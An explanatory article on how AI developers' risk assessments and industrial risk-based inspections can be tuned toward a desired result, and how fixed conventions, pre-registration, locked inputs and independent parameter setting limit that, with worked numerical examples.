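# Fixing methods and inputs in advance so that AI risk assessments cannot be tuned to a desired result

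## What a risk assessment is made of and which parts can be fixed in advance

A risk assessment is a judgement, used to make a decision, about how likely a product or activity is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Chemical companies assess the risks of their plants, banks assess the risks of their loans, and AI companies now assess the risks of their own models. The organisation doing the assessment usually benefits from a low estimate of risk, and competent people could reasonably disagree about many of the choices involved. The organisation can therefore often get the result it wants without breaking any rule of good practice. One remedy is to fix those choices before anyone knows what result they will produce.

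Suppose a company has finished training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The company has published a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. If a model could significantly help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the company will not release it without those safeguards. The safeguards need two more months of work, but the launch is three weeks away, and everyone on the team that must assess the model knows this.

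In the first round of tests, the model scores just over the threshold. One employee correctly points out that the marking software passed two wrong answers. Another argues that the test gave the model ten attempts at each task when a real user would give up after three, which is debatable. The team fixes the marking, cuts the attempts to three and reruns the tests, and the model scores under the threshold. Nobody has lied, and each change has a reason. But if the model had first scored well under the threshold, probably nobody would have checked the marking or the number of attempts.

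### What a frontier developer's assessment contains

The company is invented, but its procedure follows a common pattern, described in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the published policies of twelve developers. A developer names a few kinds of severe harm, most often biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and usually sets capability thresholds for them. Staff then run capability tests, which range from sets of questions to trials of how much better people perform a task with the model's help. If the results come near a threshold, staff judge the safeguards against theft of the model and against its misuse (for example, filters on dangerous requests). They write up a conclusion, and senior managers approve it or hold the model back.

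Companies and governments rely partly on the tests in risk assessments to make highly consequential decisions about release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) cites recent models that triggered stronger protections by crossing thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An internal risk assessment, meaning the developer's own assessment of its model, may also cover a model that only the company's staff use. According to the same paper, outside assurance largely misses the risks of internal use before release.

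The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, adds a written justification. Under the code, a developer identifies its model's risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. Before putting the model on the market, it sends the EU's AI Office a report that explains its reasons for going ahead, the safety margin it allowed, the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold, and how it reached the decision.

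Developers mostly write the rules they apply. Of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine contained capability thresholds and all twelve included provisions for updates. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds, but it lets them choose the thresholds.

### Eight parts, with a choice in each

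A risk assessment of an AI model or a refinery has eight parts: scope, scenarios, a model of harm, parameter values, tests, interpretation, a threshold and a decision. This order roughly follows the international standards with which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares current AI practice.

The scope specifies which version of the model the team is assessing, which tools it can use, and who is using it. A team could assess the product that customers will get and leave out use inside the company, where the most advanced systems are often used first. Scenarios describe, step by step, how harm could occur. In one that Ziosi and colleagues sketch, a criminal group with moderate resources uses AI to collect email addresses, generate malicious software and write convincing messages, and then holds small firms' data to ransom. The European Commission's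 code calls only for an "appropriate" number of scenarios in "appropriate" detail. A team that wanted a low risk estimate could leave out people with some training, whom the model can help enough to cause harm, and write only about complete beginners, who need more help than it can give.

The model of harm is the calculation or argument that leads from a scenario to a probability and a severity. Many AI assessments barely have one. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that a capability score is an input to a risk model, and that developers' public estimates mostly stop at the score. They also find that published attempts to quantify risk tend to neglect how one step depends on another. An attacker who manages one step of an attack may well have the skill for the next, so multiplying the steps' probabilities as if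 they were independent is convenient but may be wrong.

The analyst must also decide what to compare the risk with. Ziosi and colleagues found developers measuring added risk against human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. If each model is compared with the one before and adds only a little risk, every assessment can be reassuring while the total risk rises.

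Parameter values are the numbers that go into the model of harm, such as how many groups would attempt an attack and how much time the AI would save them. Historical data on rare, severe events are scarce, so analysts may ask experts for estimates, and the choice of experts can change those estimates.

Tests supply some of these values, and they are unusually easy to adjust. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, separates what such a test measures into five parts: the model, the method for drawing out harmful behaviour, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling method. Changing any of the last four changes the result, even if the model stays the same. A team can give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or a weaker harness (the software around the model during a test, including its prompts, tools and memory). According to the Future of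 Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European code requires signatories to use methods that are at least state of the art and that match the abilities of likely misusers, but someone still has to decide who those misusers are and what the state of the art is.

The team then interprets the results. Kaur calculates how far finding no harmful answers to 520 harmful prompts should shift the odds between two hypotheses, one with twice the harm rate of the other. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the odds on the worse hypothesis fall about fourteenfold. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the odds fall by only about a quarter. A team could truthfully report "we found no harmful outputs in 520 attempts" in both cases, and let readers take it as evidence of safety even where it is almost none. The calculation doesn't require test results,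 so a developer could do it before testing and write down what it could claim if the model gave no harmful answers.

A threshold is the level that a result must stay below. In older industries it is often a number. In American aviation, for example, it is one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, and Ziosi and colleagues note that the regulator sets that figure. AI thresholds mostly describe abilities, and the ones METR quotes depend on phrases such as "significantly help" and "meaningful" assistance. A team can therefore decide how much help counts as significant after seeing how much the model gives.

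The last part of a risk assessment is the decision about what to do with the result. Some developers will not release a model that crosses a threshold, while others require further safeguards, and somebody must judge whether those are adequate. Ziosi and colleagues describe the evidence on how well such safeguards work as severely limited, so a team could accept that its model has crossed the threshold and still release it on time by judging the new safeguards good enough. The European code calls for a safety margin to account for this kind of uncertainty, but Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave it out.

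### Tuning, and how it differs from fraud, disagreement and error

Tuning means choosing methods, inputs or interpretations because of the result they give, knowingly or not. It differs from fraud, which involves reporting something false, such as a score that doesn't match the test log. An investigator with access to the records can prove fraud, but may find only acceptable steps in the records of a tuned assessment.

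Honest disagreement is harder to tell apart from tuning. One analyst might allow the model ten attempts and another three, each for reasons unrelated to the launch. They differ from an analyst who is tuning only in that they would keep their choices if the result went the other way, and a reader of a single report cannot check this.

A plain error, such as the marking fault in the invented case, is wrong by any standard and may push the result in either direction. The team was right to correct it, but the decision to look for it introduced tuning, because people who search for errors only in unwelcome results will remove only the errors that count against them.

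People can tune a result without acting in bad faith. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, recounts how psychologists learned this after many of their published findings failed to replicate. They shifted their attention from outright fraud to flexible decisions that researchers could make "intentionally or inadvertently", such as which data to exclude, when to stop collecting and which outcome to report. Even someone who runs a single analysis can tune the result if they chose that analysis based on the data.

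Vaccaro argues that the temptation to rerun an experiment and discard unwanted results is greater with AI agents, because another run takes seconds and costs pennies, and the discarded runs leave no trace in the published paper. She is writing about behavioural research, and some parts of a developer's assessment, such as trials with human participants, are slower and more expensive to repeat. Her point applies best to automated capability tests, which a team can rerun overnight.

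A company can try to weaken the motive to tune an assessment toward a desired result. ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, reports that the European code's examples of a healthy risk culture include staff incentives and independence meant to encourage unbiased assessments. Fixing methods and inputs in advance reduces the opportunity to tune the result.

### Four kinds of lock

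Locking a choice means fixing it before anyone knows how it will affect the result, so that any later change is visible or needs approval. There are four ways to do this.

A pre-specified convention is a shared rule, written before any particular case arises, for a choice that analysts could defensibly make in several ways. An example is "Give every model ten attempts at each task."

Third-party parameter setting takes the numbers out of the assessor's hands: someone with no stake in the result supplies them.

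Pre-registration means filing the plan for a particular study or assessment, including its decision rule, before seeing the data. In Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents, the plan specifies the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the limit on retries, how refusals will be treated, and what result will count for or against the hypothesis.

A locked input is a data set, parameter value or software version that someone has frozen and recorded before running the calculation.

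| Lock | Parts it can fix | Who holds it | When to set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-specified convention | Scope, a minimum list of scenarios, the form of the harm model, test rules, threshold, decision rule | A regulator or standards body; more weakly, the developer through its own policy | Before any particular model comes up for assessment |
| Third-party parameter setting | Parameter values, numerical thresholds | A regulator, or experts whom the developer neither picks nor pays | Before the developer calculates |
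| Pre-registration | Tests, exclusions, interpretation and decision rule for one model | A registry or other outside body that dates the plan | Before the first test result |
| Locked input | Model version, test set, harness, data, software | Someone outside the assessing team who keeps a copy or a digital fingerprint | Before the calculation or test run |

Conventions and pre-registered plans are easy to confuse because both set rules in advance, but a convention covers all cases and a plan covers only one. The drafters of a convention cannot know which way it will push the result for a model that does not exist yet. A convention also makes different developers' results comparable, though it may suit a particular model badly. A plan can suit its case well, but the people who write it already know the model and may have a fair idea of how it will score.

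A team may already know a great deal about how a test will turn out when it registers the plan, because it could have tried many versions in private and chosen the one that worked. Vaccaro answers this objection by having researchers disclose their pilot runs: how many prompts they tried, on which models, and whether the results shaped the plan. She concedes that a dishonest team can still lie, though it then leaves a record that others can check. The problem is worse for developers than for academics, because a developer's staff will normally have been using the model for weeks before the formal assessment begins.

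A third party helps only if it has no stake in the result. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the "external" assessor, defined the scope and sometimes could veto publication. A developer with that much control can go expert shopping, which means commissioning several assessments, or changing assessor, and using the most favourable result. Touzet and colleagues outline a division of labour in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the output with risk limits they set beforehand. That would fix the threshold in advance, but the developer would still supply the parameter values, and the audit would be the only check on them.

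A plan fixed in advance also needs a procedure for departures, because the team may run into something it did not foresee. Vaccaro accepts departures from a registered plan if researchers disclose and justify them. The natural tool for this is a deviation log, which records each departure with its reason, date and effect on the result. The European Commission's code has a similar requirement for conventions. A developer that updates its safety framework must add a changelog that gives a version number, the date, and how and why the text has changed. A staged plan makes some departures unnecessary because the team writes down its responses in advance, for instance that it will switch to harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

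Pre-registration is still rare in AI safety testing. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls it "virtually non-existent". That study was itself pre-registered, including the margin for treating two test conditions as equivalent (two percentage points either way), and it reports its deviations from the plan.

Part of a risk assessment cannot be fixed in advance. The European code calls for developers to do open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, which a team cannot list beforehand. For research, Vaccaro proposes letting researchers explore freely, labelling that work as exploration, and checking any important findings with a new, registered test.

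## Theory: how far free choices can move a risk estimate

Analysts often estimate a risk by multiplying several numbers, so modest changes to each number can change the result a lot. One example is the ransom scenario sketched by Ziosi and colleagues, in which criminals use AI to break into small firms' systems. The values below are invented, and we assume that a competent analyst could defend any value between half and twice the central one.

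| Factor | Central value | Favourable end |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups that attempt such an attack in a year | 50 | 25 |
| Share that use the model | 20% | 10% |
| Share of those that get past its safeguards | 20% | 10% |
| Share of those that complete an attack | 40% | 20% |
| Firms hit per completed attack | 20 | 10 |
| Loss per firm | $1 million | $500,000 |
| **Expected loss in a year** | **$16 million** | **$250,000** |

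An analyst who picks the favourable end of every range halves the estimate six times, which leaves 1/64 of the central figure. A critic could not call any single choice unreasonable. An analyst who wanted an alarming number could just as easily defend an estimate of a little over $1 billion.

If someone else locks four of the six factors at their central values, the analyst can halve only the other two, so the lowest possible estimate rises to a quarter of the central one, or $4 million. In general, if *k* factors are open and the analyst can defend dividing each central value by up to *m*, the lowest estimate is 1/*m*^*k* of the central one.

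An honest analyst would almost never get such low figures. If the analyst picks each value independently and uniformly on a logarithmic scale within its range, the chance of an estimate below $1 million, a sixteenth of the central figure, is 1 in 720.

For AI, a factor of two is a modest allowance. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) adapts methods from nuclear power and aerospace, and has assessors estimate likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude. If each of the six factors had a band whose top was ten times its bottom, an analyst could divide the estimate by 1,000 by moving from the middle of every band to the bottom. With four factors locked, the analyst could still divide it by ten.

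### Linked factors, dominant factors and the choice of method

The six factors may depend on one another. If the analyst assumes that most attackers are beginners, fewer of them will get past the safeguards, fewer will complete an attack, and each attack will hit fewer firms. This one assumption can halve all three factors and so divide the estimate by eight. Fixing it in advance therefore constrains all three.

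A choice that lowers one factor can also raise another. An analyst who counts only expert groups might halve the number of groups, but experts succeed more often. If their success rate is double, the product of the two factors stays the same. Using the low value for both would mean assuming two different sets of attackers, so the lowest coherent estimate is 1/16 of the central one instead of 1/64.

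Positive correlation between an analyst's choices on different factors makes tuning harder to detect. If the choices were independent, about two-thirds of honest analysts would come within a factor of 2.7 of the central estimate. If every pair of factors had a correlation of 0.5, that range would widen to a factor of 6.3, because an analyst who is low on one factor would tend to be low on the others. A very low estimate would then be weaker evidence of tuning.

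Sometimes one factor matters more than all the rest. Suppose analysts know five factors to within about 10%, but know the number of criminal groups only to within a factor of 30. Locking the five well-known factors would still let an analyst divide the estimate by 30, while locking only the number of groups would let them divide it by 1.6. A developer could therefore lock most of its inputs and keep nearly all its freedom to change the estimate.

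All of this assumes that the formula stays the same. An analyst who can also choose the method may be able to move the estimate even further. Economists often fit a model by picking a few features of the data, called moments (an average, for instance), and finding the parameter values that make the model reproduce them. Andrews and Sanders (2026), in *The Incredible Flexibility of Moment Matching*, prove that if the model is only an approximation, a researcher who knows the data can, under certain technical conditions, choose moments that make any parameter value the unique answer. In many cases the standard error hardly grows, so readers can't detect the problem from the stated precision. The proof concerns an adversarial researcher working with economic models, so it doesn't show what risk assessors usually do. The paper discusses committing to the moments in advance as one remedy.

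Andrews (2025) recommends that economists more often report the J-statistic, a standard measure of how badly a model fits the chosen moments. In large samples, this statistic also measures the range of estimates a researcher could reach at a given standard error. A risk assessor could similarly publish the lowest and highest estimates defensible choices allow. In the ransom example, readers would see $250,000 and $1 billion beside the headline figure.

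### Expert shopping

A company that cannot adjust an assessment may be able to buy a different one from another analyst. Suppose that analysts work independently and in good faith, and that their estimates are lognormal, so the logarithms follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of ten. About 16% of analysts will then report less than a tenth of the median estimate.

If the company commissions four assessments, the chance that all four come out above a tenth of the median is 0.84 to the fourth power, or almost exactly one half. So the lowest of the four is typically about a tenth of the median. Where a typical analyst would report $16 million, the company can typically show a report with an estimate of $1.6 million. The company has tuned the result by choosing which report to use, even though none of the analysts tuned anything.

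The first few extra assessments bring most of the gain. The lowest of two is typically about 0.29 of the median, and the lowest of ten about 1/32. If the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale were half as large, the lowest of four would be about a third of the median, so a convention that brings analysts' estimates closer together reduces the gain from shopping.

If the company has to disclose all four assessments, readers can use the median and ignore the lowest. Commissioning more assessments then no longer helps the company, because each new one is as likely to fall above the true median as below it. Disclosing only the number of assessments would also be useful, since a reader who knew that a figure was the lowest of four could multiply it by ten.

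Disclosure has to cover every commission, including any the company cancelled after seeing a draft, so an outside body would need to record each contract before the analyst starts work. Disclosure would not stop a company from hiring four analysts known for low estimates, and it would not correct an error that all four share, perhaps because they use the same data.

### Sharp thresholds

Suppose a developer may release its model if the expected loss is below $5 million a year, and must otherwise spend eight weeks on stronger safeguards. If its first estimate is $16 million, it has to divide that by more than 3.2. Lowering each of the six factors by about 18% is enough, and few readers would question a difference that small. A developer whose first estimate was $5.2 million needs to cut the total by only about 4%. The same 4% cut would not change the decision for a developer with an estimate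 of $1 million or $50 million.

How far staff will lower a risk estimate depends on how much delay they avoid by doing so. Suppose they will accept one doubtful halving of the estimate for every two weeks saved. If exceeding a limit means an eight-week delay, they would accept up to four halvings, enough to bring an estimate as high as 16 times the limit down to it. If a sliding scale replaced the limit and added one week of safeguard work for each doubling of the risk, a halving would save only one week, and staff would leave the estimate alone. If the scale added three weeks per doubling, they would again have reason to lower the estimate, at every level of risk.

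Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. A company that sets its limit in advance cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But the limit also makes the consequence of each estimate obvious, which gives the company an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. Koessler and colleagues warn that because estimating AI risk is uncertain and subjective, companies can produce the results they want with "an added veneer of plausibility".

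They reply that regulators could verify companies' estimates, and might have to make their own. Regulators could also require companies to involve more assessors, with different backgrounds and from outside the company. Or companies could divide the estimate among assessors. For a biological attack, different assessors would judge how much the model helps with the idea, with acquiring the material, and with magnifying, formulating and releasing it.

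Splitting the steps among assessors makes it hard for any one of them to aim at the limit, but they can still all lean the same way. If five assessors know what the company hopes for and each halves their figure, the product falls to 1/32 of its original value. The company may still write the list of steps and combine the answers. Using outside assessors brings back the problem of expert shopping unless the company discloses everyone it hires.

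Koessler and colleagues conclude that, until risk estimates become more reliable, risk limits should inform decisions but not determine them. They would use the limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, because capability tests are less uncertain than risk estimates. This reduces the incentive to produce a low estimate, but if a limit is only one consideration among several, managers can decide how much weight to give it after they see the estimate.

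### Safety cases and motivated reasoning

Some developers and researchers propose to justify a release with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calls constructing a safety case an example of motivated reasoning. Developers who write a safety case for their own model may be trying to show that it is safe rather than to find out whether it is. They might, for instance, test its hacking ability on tasks that are unlikely to reveal that ability.

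Writing a safety case after development can make this worse, because a team that starts when the model is finished already knows which conclusion the company needs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises justifying a system's safety after development, which is only part of what safety engineers use safety cases for.

The problem remains when the argument's claims are given probabilities. Barrett and colleagues examine part of an argument about cyberattacks that depends on three claims, including that monitoring will detect every new kind of attack within a day. For illustration, they give the claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. If the claims are independent and together suffice for the conclusion, multiplying their probabilities gives the conclusion a probability of 43%. Adding five percentage points to each of the three raises the result to 52%, which changes the conclusion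 from probably false to probably true.

The analyst can also choose how to combine the numbers. Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues apply, includes a more cautious rule that subtracts the sum of the doubts (40%, 10% and 20%) from 100%, which gives 30% from the same inputs. Barrett and colleagues also calculate that a fragment with seven components needs about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall, and they doubt that developers could reach such levels for claims about the future.

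Barrett and colleagues propose setting one bias against another. The developer's team makes the strongest case it can, and challengers try to find gaps in it. The team first looks for its own mistakes, then colleagues who did not work on the case review it, and finally outsiders do, with revisions after each round. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, where the biases of the defence and the prosecution largely correct each other. They cite an external review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. One participant attributed this finding partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

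That example shows that challengers can catch a serious error, but it doesn't show that opposing biases usually cancel. A developer knows its model better than any challenger, and often decides what the challenger can see. The comparison with a trial also leaves out the judge and the rules of evidence, which are in place before the case begins. A safety case has less of this structure. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents the freedom to choose methods to suit each system as an advantage, because it will keep the approach useful as AI changes, but this freedom also gives a developer room to tune the result.

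### When to demand a plan in advance

Economists have studied how a decision-maker can use the expertise of an analyst who has a stake in the outcome without letting the analyst select the results. *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2024) gives the example of a drug regulator that relies on a manufacturer. The regulator first announces how it will decide. The manufacturer then files a plan, sees the results and chooses which to report, but it cannot falsify them. The regulator cannot tell whether a missing result ever existed, because an experiment may have failed for innocent reasons.

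In this model, the regulator needs a plan only if the manufacturer has private information and different interests. If both wanted the same decision, the manufacturer could explain afterwards what it knew. If the regulator knew which results existed, it could demand them all and reject any manufacturer that refused. For automated AI tests, an outside body with complete logs would have much of this power, though the logs would not include tests that the developer chose never to run.

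Kasy and Spiess calculate that if an analyst can choose which of up to ten results to report, and the reader takes those at face value, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one nearly half the time. The reader could insist on seeing all ten, but some are usually unavailable, so the test would then rarely detect a real effect.

The best solution lets the manufacturer choose any statistical test before it sees the data, provided the test would be valid if every result were reported. The regulator then makes the worst assumption about any result the test needs but the manufacturer does not report. A manufacturer that expects data from only two sites can name those two in its plan and avoid a penalty for missing results from the others. Kasy and Spiess prove that without a plan, the regulator cannot use the manufacturer's private expertise at all. For a dangerous-capability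 test, the worst assumption would be that an unreported result showed the dangerous ability.

Plans still lose information. In an illustration based on experiments that paid people to press buttons, an analyst who knows that data from two treatments will be available has a 52% chance of detecting an effect with the best plan, and 50% with a simpler, standard test. If the treatments have only a 50% and a 70% chance of being available, the figures fall to 32% and 26%. Much of that drop comes from the missing data, but the best simple plan uses only the second treatment, even when data from the first arrive. The model leaves out the work of writing a complicated plan, reviewers who could ask for more results, and the analyst's reputation.

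Kasy and Spiess assume that people who work alone have no reason to cheat themselves. But if motivated reasoning is partly unconscious, as psychologists' experience with flexible analysis suggests, even an analyst with no one to persuade might benefit from a plan. Kasy and Spiess mention a related argument, based on preferences that change over time, but do not pursue it.

Fixing a method in advance is not enough, because a researcher who wants a large estimate can commit to a biased method that produces one. *Optimal Estimation when Researcher and Social Preferences are Misaligned* (Spiess, 2017) shows that for randomised experiments, a good solution is to require an unbiased method, meaning one that gives the right answer on average, and leave the researcher free to make it more precise.

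Spiess illustrates this with a worker who would earn $1,190 after a training programme and $1,080 without it, so the true effect is $110. A coin toss decides whether the worker gets the training, and the researcher sees only one of the two figures. A crude unbiased method doubles the observed earnings and adds a minus sign if the worker was not trained. It gives either $2,380 or −$2,160, which averages $110 but is useless in any single case. If the researcher uses data on other workers to predict earnings of about $1,100, and subtracts that before doubling, the estimates become $180 or $40, which still average $110. A bad prediction would leave the average unchanged and only make the estimate less precise, so a researcher who wants a large number gains nothing by predicting badly.

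For risk assessment, this suggests fixing in advance the choices that can push the estimate in one direction and leaving open those that affect only its precision. A trial in which researchers randomly give some participants access to a model is close to Spiess's setting. Estimating how often terrorists will attempt an attack is far from it, because nobody can randomise the attempts or check whether the method is right on average.

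Strict rules can also change which tests a developer plans. Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025) study a similar problem in academic publishing, where the rules for accepting papers influence both which studies researchers carry out and whether they manipulate them. A rule that treats every missing result as the worst possible one gives a developer a reason to plan fewer tests. A convention that sets a minimum list of tests would limit this.

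### Errors in locked values and tuning elsewhere

A lock stops an analyst from choosing a value for the result it gives, but the locked value can still be wrong. Suppose a convention puts the share of criminal groups that get past the safeguards at 5%, when the true share is 20%. Every estimate will be too low by a factor of four, and the deviation logs will be empty because everyone followed the rule. More assessments will not help if they all use the same value. An analyst free to tune this factor within the defensible range could at most have halved it, so in this case the lock causes a larger error than the tuning it prevents.

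Locks also push tuning towards whatever remains open. The developer with a $16 million estimate and a $5 million limit can reach the limit by cutting each of the six factors by 18% if all are open. If only two are open, it has to cut each by 44%, which readers are more likely to question. If only one is open, the lowest estimate it can defend is $8 million, so it must either add the safeguards or change something other than the six numbers. For example, it could assess a version of the model without internet access and get under the limit without changing any locked value.

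## Comparison trials in risk-based inspection of industrial plant

The ransom example relied on an assumption about how far competent analysts could differ. In plant inspection, British researchers measured this by having several teams assess the same equipment and comparing the results, an exercise called a round robin.

Refineries and chemical plants hold flammable and toxic fluids under pressure in vessels and pipes. Corrosion, cracking and other damage slowly weaken the metal. Inspectors traditionally examined each type of equipment at fixed intervals, even when a particular item had a good record. Risk-based inspection (RBI) bases what to inspect, and when, on the estimated probability and consequence of failure.

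The method spread from the American oil industry. In *Sunsetting API RP 581 Risk-Based Inspection Semi-Quantitative Methodology*, Kaley (2025) recounts that most US refining companies joined a project led by the American Petroleum Institute (API) in 1993, after several serious accidents. They wanted a way to rank equipment by risk, but judged that the computers of the time could not handle a fully quantitative method. Their simplified version eventually became API 581, which refineries around the world now use.

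### Why a low estimate is worth money

A risk-based inspection assessment gives each item of equipment a risk level and a date for its next inspection. If the estimated risk is low, that date is later.

Postponing an internal examination can save a lot of money, because the operator usually has to shut the vessel down, empty it and clean it, and may lose production from everything connected to it. *Extending the Internal Examination Intervals for Pressure Vessels Using an RBI Approach* (2009) describes how a low risk of failure may justify a longer interval between these shutdowns. According to Kaley, RBI has often reduced costs by cutting unnecessary inspections and replacing internal examinations with external methods, although lower cost was not a stated objective.

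The savings can be legitimate. API's *Risk-Based Inspection Methodology* (2016) explains that in most plants a small share of the equipment carries a large share of the risk, so an operator can inspect those items more and the rest less. Kaley credits RBI with greatly reducing leaks over 30 years, though she helped develop it and works for a company that sells reliability services.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, is more guarded. *Risk based inspection (RBI)*, its guidance to inspectors, lists reducing the cost of legal compliance among the main reasons companies adopt the method. HSE expects operators to be clear about their reasons and warns that badly applied RBI can lead to dangerous failures.

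An operator also has a strong reason to want an accurate estimate, since a ruptured vessel can kill staff and destroy the plant. But a rupture is unlikely in any one year, while the cost of a shutdown is certain and comes out of the current budget.

### The calculation in API 581

API 581 calculates the probability that a vessel or pipe will leak or rupture in a year, and combines it with the consequence:

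**Probability of failure = generic failure frequency × damage factor × management factor**

**Risk = probability of failure × consequence of failure**

The generic failure frequency is a starting value for a type of equipment. Cenosco's *RBI 581 Methodology*, a software manual, describes it as representative of failure data from refineries and petrochemical plants. The analyst looks up the value in a table published by API.

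The damage factor adjusts that value for the condition of the item. For a thinning wall, it depends mainly on the fraction of its last known thickness that the analyst expects the wall to have lost. According to WRC (2014), a Welding Research Council bulletin, the table of damage factors in the first edition also took account of how many inspections the item had undergone and how effective they were. A good inspection lowers the factor because it leaves less doubt about the true corrosion rate.

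The management factor represents how well the whole site looks after its equipment, and so how likely staff are to find damage in time. A site usually calculates it with a questionnaire or scoring system, and it is the same for every item there.

The consequence of failure can cover injuries, lost production and damage to the environment. The analyst compares the resulting risk with a target, which the operator normally sets. Risk rises as damage accumulates, and an inspection is recommended as the risk approaches the target. API points out that an inspection reduces uncertainty about the damage, not the risk itself. The operator can then calculate the risk more accurately and repair the equipment if necessary.

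API has revised the method several times. The current fourth edition, *Risk-Based Inspection Methodology* (API, 2025), was published in January 2025 and runs to 692 pages. API now describes the procedures as "semiquantitative", whereas it called them "quantitative" in the 2016 edition. Fuji, Kobayashi and Tanaka (2025) compare the two editions in a Japanese article and report that the basic concept of the risk calculation has not changed, but that API has updated the modules for thinning and cracking. The companion standard, API 580, gives the general principles of RBI. API lists the fourth edition of that standard, from August 2023, as current, with an addendum from March 2025.

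A new edition can therefore change a vessel's inspection date even if the vessel has not changed. An operator that calculated the date under both editions before deciding when to switch could choose the later date. Recording the edition and software version before the calculation would prevent this.

### One vessel, worked through

In this example, a steel vessel's wall measured 22 mm ten years ago and measures 20 mm today. All the numbers are invented, including the damage factors, which are much simpler than API's.

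- Generic failure frequency: 0.00003 a year
- Management factor: 1
- Consequence of failure: $10 million
- Risk target: $6,000 a year

With a damage factor of 1, the risk is 0.00003 × $10 million, or $300 a year, so the vessel reaches the target at a damage factor of 20. The next table shows how the damage factor depends on the expected metal loss and the analyst's grade for the last inspection.

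| Expected loss since the last measurement, as a share of thickness | Ineffective inspection | Fairly effective | Highly effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| 15% | 100 | 20 | 6 |
| 20% | 300 | 80 | 20 |

The wall has lost 2 mm in ten years. That is 0.2 mm a year, or 1% of its present thickness each year. If the last inspection was fairly effective, the damage factor will reach 20 when the wall has lost 15% of its present thickness, so the next inspection is due in 15 years.

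But if each thickness reading could be wrong by half a millimetre, the true loss over the ten years could be anything from 1 mm to 3 mm, and an analyst could defend any corrosion rate from 0.1 to 0.3 mm a year. The grade of the inspection may also be debatable. According to ReliaWiki's *Probability of Failure*, the second edition of API 581 gave an examination of 50% to 100% of the surface, with thickness measurements, as one example of a highly effective internal inspection for general thinning. Two analysts could give different grades to an inspection described in an old report as "most of the shell examined".

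| Assumed corrosion rate | Ineffective inspection | Fairly effective | Highly effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm a year | 7 years | 10 years | 13 years |
| 0.2 mm a year | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| 0.1 mm a year | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |

The inspection interval for the same vessel ranges from 7 to 40 years. An interval of 40 years would look odd to any experienced inspector, but changing it from 15 years to 20 requires only a better grade for one past inspection.

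Small changes in inputs can matter too. If the plant shuts down for maintenance every four years, a vessel due for inspection in year 15 has to be inspected at the year-12 shutdown. Reducing the assumed corrosion rate from 0.2 to 0.1875 mm a year, a 6% change that is well within the measurement error, moves the due date to year 16, so the operator can wait four more years for the next shutdown.

The other inputs have less effect here. If the analyst halves the consequence to $5 million, the damage factor can rise to 40 before the vessel reaches the target. In this example that happens when the wall has lost about 17.5% of its thickness, so the interval grows from 15 years to 17.5. Halving the corrosion rate instead doubles the interval from 15 years to 30.

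Halving the management factor would also add only 2.5 years to the inspection interval, but for every similar vessel on the site. An operator that scores its own questionnaire generously can lengthen many intervals without changing the data for any one vessel.

API 581 therefore fixes the formula, the generic frequencies and the way to calculate a damage factor, but the operator still supplies the corrosion rate, grades the inspections, scores its own management and decides which damage mechanisms to include. The standard is also voluntary unless a regulator or the company requires it. API states that it doesn't intend its publications to prevent anyone from using other practices.

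### The Health and Safety Laboratory's round robin

The Health and Safety Laboratory, HSE's research laboratory, tested how much RBI assessments differ in practice. W. Geary reported the trial in *Risk Based Inspection: A Case Study Evaluation of Onshore Process Plant* (2002). Seven participants assessed cases from a set of four. The laboratory did not send every case to every participant, so some comparisons involved fewer than seven assessments.

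The participants differed at each main stage of the assessment. They chose different damage mechanisms, gave different estimates of how likely the equipment was to fail and how serious a failure would be, and arrived at different inspection intervals. HSE's guidance, which lists the trial among its references, also reports "wide discrepancies" between the damage mechanisms that operators identified with their in-house and commercial tools.

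Disagreement about mechanisms matters most, because the rest of the assessment depends on which mechanisms are identified. HSE calls identifying the mechanisms and where they act the most critical part of an assessment. Some participants in the trial removed a mechanism early on and so did not consider it in the later stages.

Suppose the invented vessel could crack as well as thin, and that in year 10 the damage factors are 40 for cracking and 5 for thinning. API 581 generally adds the factors for separate mechanisms, so the total is 45 and the risk is $13,500 a year, more than twice the target. If the analyst decides at the outset that cracking cannot occur, the risk falls to $1,500 a year and the vessel can run for another five years.

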